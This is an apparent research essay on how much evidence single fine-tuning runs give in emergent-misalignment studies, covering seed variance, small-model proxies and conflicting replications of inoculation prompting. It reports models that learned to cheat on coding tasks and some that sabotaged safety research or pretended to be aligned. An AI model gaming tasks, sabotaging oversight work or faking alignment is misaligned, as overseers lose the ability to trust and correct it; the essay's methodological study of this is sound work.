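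### What one run can support

If a researcher fine-tunes a large model once on bad advice and it becomes broadly misaligned while a matched control behaves well, the result shows that the recipe can cause misalignment but gives almost no information about how often it does. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of affected runs is 2.5 to 100 percent. The lower limit is 2.5 percent because a recipe that affects 2.5 percent of runs has a 2.5 percent chance of affecting a single run, which is the cutoff for a two-sided 95 percent interval. If a second run were also affected, the lower limit would rise to 16 percent.

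The interval also assumes that the researcher would have published a run that showed no misalignment. If 20 teams each did one run of a recipe that causes misalignment in 5 percent of runs, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one team would see it, and the others might publish nothing. In an online discussion, one researcher mentioned several failed, unpublished attempts to cause broad misalignment through reward hacking.

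A claim about the recipe's average rate needs a margin of error. A single run can't provide one because it doesn't show how much runs vary, so an estimate of that spread has to come from another source. In the earlier invented example, the spread gave a margin of about 16 points either way for one run.

One clean run is very weak evidence that a recipe is safe, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of affected runs still extends up to 97.5 percent. One team trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on coding tasks full of loopholes. Both learned to cheat, and neither became broadly misaligned. The same two models did become misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning in the style of the original insecure-code study, so they weren't immune. But the team seems to have done only one main run per model, and it lists too few seeds among the possible explanations for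 the lack of misalignment. It also continued training with a prompt that called cheating evil, hoping to provoke misalignment, and saw none. That doesn't count as an independent run, because it started from a model the team had already trained.

### How large a gap between two single runs must be

Suppose a researcher trains a large model once on each of two harmful datasets, and many runs of a small model suggest that results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 8.2 × √2, or about 11.6 points. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 × 11.6, or about 23 points, to be significant at the 5 percent level. For an 80 percent chance of passing that test, the true gap would have to be about 32 points.

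This calculation assumes that the large model varies as much as the small one, that both datasets produce the same spread, that rates are normally distributed, and that the claim covers only the questions asked. It also treats 8.2 points as an exact value. If it is an estimate, the required gap depends on the number of small-model runs used to estimate it.

| Small-model runs used to estimate 8.2 points | Gap needed between two single runs |
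|---|---|
| So many that the spread is known | 23 points |
| 20 | 24 points |
| 10 | 26 points |
| 5 | 32 points |
| 3 | 50 points |

A wrong assumption about how the large model's results vary across seeds causes more error than having only a modest sample of small models. If large models vary twice as much as small ones, single runs on two equally harmful datasets would differ by more than 23 points about 33 percent of the time. If runs fall into two groups, the seed alone can produce a huge gap. In the earlier invented example, with groups near 9 and 80 percent, two runs of the same recipe would land in different groups 48 percent of the time.

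The requirement is much lower when one of the datasets is a harmless control. The test then estimates how often a gap this large would appear if the harmful data had no more effect than the harmless data, in which case both runs would vary only as much as controls do. If controls have a standard deviation of 1 point, a gap of 3 points is significant. A single run can therefore give strong evidence that insecure code causes misalignment, but almost no evidence that it causes less than bad medical advice. Researchers still need more than one control run to know how much controls vary, since a single control can be an outlier, as one was in the EMERGE experiments.

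### Borrowing the spread from small models

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use the term "proxy model" for a small model that stands in for one too expensive to train repeatedly. Researchers can train a small model enough times to get a precise estimate while keeping the dataset, fine-tuning method, questions and judge the same. But the result may not carry over to the larger model. König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone can't show whether it does, so someone has to check at the larger size. They note that small models have predicted the pretraining loss of much larger ones well, sometimes with a thousandth of the computing, but that predictions often fail for other outcomes or when the training recipe changes.

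For misalignment, one obvious obstacle is that the two models may have different average rates. Nadaf measured rates of 5.25, 4.25 and 2.25 percent at step 375 for three seeds trained on insecure code, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the seed changes the log-odds of a misaligned answer by the same amount at any rate, the standard deviation in points is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. For a large model with a rate of 28 percent, it would be

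1.5 × (0.28 × 0.72) / (0.039 × 0.961) ≈ 8 points.

A reader who applied the 1.5-point spread unchanged would accept a gap of about 4 points between two single runs as a real difference, when the threshold should be more than 20 points. The conversion is rough because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread and some of the 1.5 points is evaluation noise. It is still more sensible than assuming the same spread in points at every rate. The formula also implies that the spread shrinks again as rates approach 100 percent.

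Small and large models may also be trained by different methods, as Africa and Mani's were. In reinforcement learning, a model has to stumble on a way to cheat before it can learn from it, so chance affects the outcome in another way. Small and large models come from different pretraining runs, and in Chang and colleagues' study of refusals, the pretraining run mattered more than the final training seed. If the effect appears only above a certain size, as it may for insecure code, small models can't be used to measure how much it varies.

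### Whether larger models agree more

Studies of pretraining offer some hope that larger models vary less between seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, by measuring how much the models' next-word probabilities differed. Models of the same size became more alike early on, while learning how common each word is, then moved apart as they began to use context. Later they slowly converged again, and larger models converged faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

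Models agreed well on common words, but they agreed less on rare words at the end of training than at the start. Misaligned answers are also rare in most of these experiments, so good average agreement between large models wouldn't guarantee agreement on misalignment.

The models came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection with ten seeds per model size. Average accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, though the seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both were among the ten runs at the largest size. If two outliers fell at random, both would be at the largest size about 4 percent of the time, and both would be at the same size, whichever it was, about 18 percent of the time. The outliers are therefore weak evidence that large models are less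 stable, but they show that a generally steady training recipe can occasionally produce a bad run.

Fine-tuning may behave differently from pretraining. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, found that the noise from fine-tuning increased with model size in the BERT family. Jordan also found that the real standard deviation between fine-tuned models was about ten times as large for BERT-Large as for BERT-Base. These experiments are closer to emergent misalignment because they involve fine-tuning, but they used old, small models trained to classify text.

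Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most direct evidence on misalignment, using two seeds for each of 11 models. The standard deviation of the insecure-code effect between seeds, including evaluation noise, was about 0.61 points on the ten-point scale for the six models with at least 70 billion parameters and about 0.41 for the five smaller models. The larger models varied about 1.5 times as much, but the 95 percent interval for that ratio is 0.6 to 3.6. The larger models also had larger average effects, so the variation may depend more on the strength of the effect than on the size of the model.

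Jose and Stastny provide a better estimate for one large model, because they trained Llama-3.3-70B several times per condition. On their scale from 0 to 1, the range of scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the five cheating runs without synthetic documents and about 0.09 for the four with them. Two single runs would need to differ by about 0.13 in the first condition and 0.24 in the second to be distinguishable from seed noise. The invented 8.2 points is therefore a plausible spread for a 70-billion-parameter model, at least among runs that learned to cheat. Seed variance in a large model may not be negligible, and any borrowed figure for it is approximate.

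### Reward hacking and the conflicting replications

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became broadly misaligned. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to be aligned. The most reliable remedy they tested was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, so that learning to cheat doesn't make it broadly misaligned. The strength of these findings depends partly on how many separate runs Anthropic trained per condition, and neither of two outside replications reports that number.

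Outsiders can't retrain Anthropic's model in its original coding environments, so both replications had to use other models and tasks. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. In most runs the models learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was low and inconsistent, and the team saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny, who used five runs per condition, did see a benefit, as their inoculated models cheated but had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

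The two results on inoculation prompting conflict much less than they seem to. The institute tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, with one run for each of six prompts. Without inoculation, the same model had a combined misalignment score of only 4.3 percent in this setting. In other settings, the institute published scores for two seeds of each of three recipes: 12.8 and 10.0 percent, 10.1 and 14.8 percent, and 6.3 and 5.7 percent. These pairs imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If seeds vary as much in this setting, two single runs would have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from seed variation. Removing all the misalignment would have lowered the score by only 4.3 points, so the experiment could have missed even a complete benefit.

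That may be too pessimistic, because runs probably vary less when the average rate is lower. Converting the spread through log-odds, as before, gives a spread of about 0.9 points at a rate of 4.3 percent, so a gap would need to be about 2.5 points to be detected. Complete prevention would then be detectable, but a prompt that halved the misalignment would probably still go unnoticed. One member of the team agreed in a later discussion that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to say much about inoculation.

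Seed variance is unlikely to explain Jose and Stastny's positive result, because they had five runs per condition and inoculation also worked on models they had first trained on synthetic documents. But one of their inoculation prompts was unreliable on those models, so the prompt's wording may matter. Their result also comes from only one base model and one set of coding tasks.

Seed variance doesn't easily explain the low misalignment in the institute's runs either. The institute varied the model, the prompts and the training settings, yet the highest combined score it listed was about 15 percent. The cause is more likely to be the models, the tasks or the evaluation. The institute used a strict judge that counted only clear signs of bad intent, and the two teams' combined scores covered different tests. On one test that both teams used, in which the model can frame a colleague, the institute's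 Olmo models had rates of up to 71 percent. Two seeds of one recipe scored 65 and 39 percent on that test, so a paper that reported only one of those runs could have given a very different impression.

Training the same model on each team's tasks, with and without inoculation, would be a direct way to resolve the disagreement. Each of the four combinations would need several seeds and the same set of tests. If inoculation helped only on Jose and Stastny's tasks, the difference in tasks would probably explain the disagreement. If it helped on both teams' tasks, the institute's experiment probably had too few runs or too little misalignment to detect the benefit.

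### Many experiments inside one run

Some researchers get many independent measurements from one training run. For example, to measure how well a model memorizes documents, they can take 1,000 documents, put a random half into the training data, and compare how well the model predicts the two halves. Each document then serves as a separate small experiment.

König and colleagues explain that this works only under two conditions. The included and excluded documents must be comparable, which random selection ensures, and training on one document must not affect the outcome for another, which they call "no interference". The second condition is hard to satisfy because every document changes the same weights. They point out that researchers have discussed it far less than the first.

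Emergent misalignment can't meet the second condition because training on code changes the answers to questions about money or marriage, which is a kind of interference. Broad misalignment is a property of the whole model, so one run with 6,000 insecure-code examples is still one experiment. A single run can support comparisons, such as whether the model misbehaves more on medical prompts than on financial ones, but they apply only to that trained model.

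König and colleagues also define a recipe differently, by including the random seeds, so the effect they define is that of a change in training under particular seeds. A claim that a dataset causes misalignment in general has to average over seeds as well.

They recommend combining research strategies where possible, because each has different weaknesses. Twenty runs of a small model and one of a large model make a sensible pair. The small-model runs show whether the result holds across seeds, and the large-model run shows whether it appears at the larger size. If the two disagree, a second run of the large model is more useful than another twenty runs of the small one.

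### When a single run is convincing

Researchers usually defend single runs on grounds of cost. This defense is hard to answer at the largest scale, where developers may be able to train a model only once, but it is less convincing for cheap fine-tuning methods such as LoRA. Jose and Stastny managed four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition at 70 billion parameters, with only 24 training steps in each. Still, one run of a large model is better than none, provided that the claim is modest.

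A very large effect can also make up for having only one run, especially when the control varies little. But the size of the effect isn't enough by itself, because runs of the same recipe can split into an affected group and an unaffected one. A drop from 80 to 9 percent after a new safety method could mean that the method works or that the second run happened to fall in the unaffected group. Evidence that the original recipe affects nearly every run would make it much more likely that the method works.

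A dose-response pattern, in which more of the suspected cause produces more of the effect, is better evidence than one large gap. For example, Zhang and colleagues usually saw misalignment rise roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. Suppose a researcher trains a large model once at each of five shares of harmful data, from 0 to 100 percent. If the share made no difference, the five misalignment rates would increase at every step only 1 time in 120. The scatter around the trend would also give a rough idea of how much runs vary. The five models must come from separate runs with different seeds, because five checkpoints of one run each start from the weights of the one before and wouldn't give the same evidence.

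Agreement across datasets works in a similar way. Even if Wang and colleagues had trained only one seed per dataset, the contrast between good and bad answers in all nine domains would have given a sign test of

2 / 2⁹ ≈ 0.004.

Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment offers similar support across models, with significant misalignment in all 12.

This defense is limited because the runs can share other causes, such as a common seed. Another shared cause in Wang and colleagues' runs is that GPT-4o wrote the answers in every domain.

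### What more checkpoints and tests add

Several checkpoints from one run show when misalignment begins and whether it lasts, which helps rule out a brief spike at the end of training. They can also reveal a faulty run. In van der Wal and colleagues' collection, only the two outlier models had sudden jumps in training loss, so a researcher with just one of them would have had a warning.

Extra checkpoints can't replace extra seeds. At step 180, the rates from Nadaf's runs on the teaching version of the dataset didn't overlap with those from the runs on insecure code (p = 0.10). At step 375, the rates were 6.0 to 8.0 percent for the teaching version and 2.25 to 5.25 percent for insecure code (p = 0.10 again). The second checkpoint shows that the difference lasted. But both checkpoints come from the same six runs, so multiplying the two p-values to get 0.01 would be a mistake.

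The design effect applies to checkpoints as well as responses. If r is the correlation between a run's deviations from the recipe's average at any two checkpoints, averaging c checkpoints gives as much information as

c / (1 + (c − 1)r)

separate runs. With five checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 runs. This also assumes that the recipe's average is the same at every checkpoint, which is often false while misalignment is still rising.

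Testing one model on more benchmarks has a similar limit. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o replication, fine-tuning on insecure code made the model worse on all six benchmarks, and untruthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by 19.5 percentage points. This shows how broad the change was and makes it unlikely that the result depends on one odd set of questions or one judge's mistakes. But if the seed made that model unusually misaligned, all six scores would probably be worse for the same reason.

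### Questions to ask about a single-run result

- How many times did the researchers train a model in each condition? A large number of answers, scenarios or checkpoints doesn't answer this, and neither does an error bar calculated from them.
- Would they have published the opposite result, and did they try other seeds or settings first?
- Is the claim that the effect can happen, or that it happens often? One run supports only the first.
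- If they compare two conditions, is one of them a harmless control, and how much do such controls vary? If both conditions cause misalignment, is the gap still convincing with a between-run standard deviation of 8 points, or of 16?
- If they borrowed the spread from smaller models, did those models have similar misalignment rates and the same kind of training? Did anyone check the figure with even two runs of the large model?
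- Could runs of this recipe fall into two groups?
- If the model showed no misalignment, did the same tests detect it in a model known to be misaligned?
- When a replication disagrees, did it have enough misalignment and enough runs to detect the original effect, and what else did it change besides the seed?
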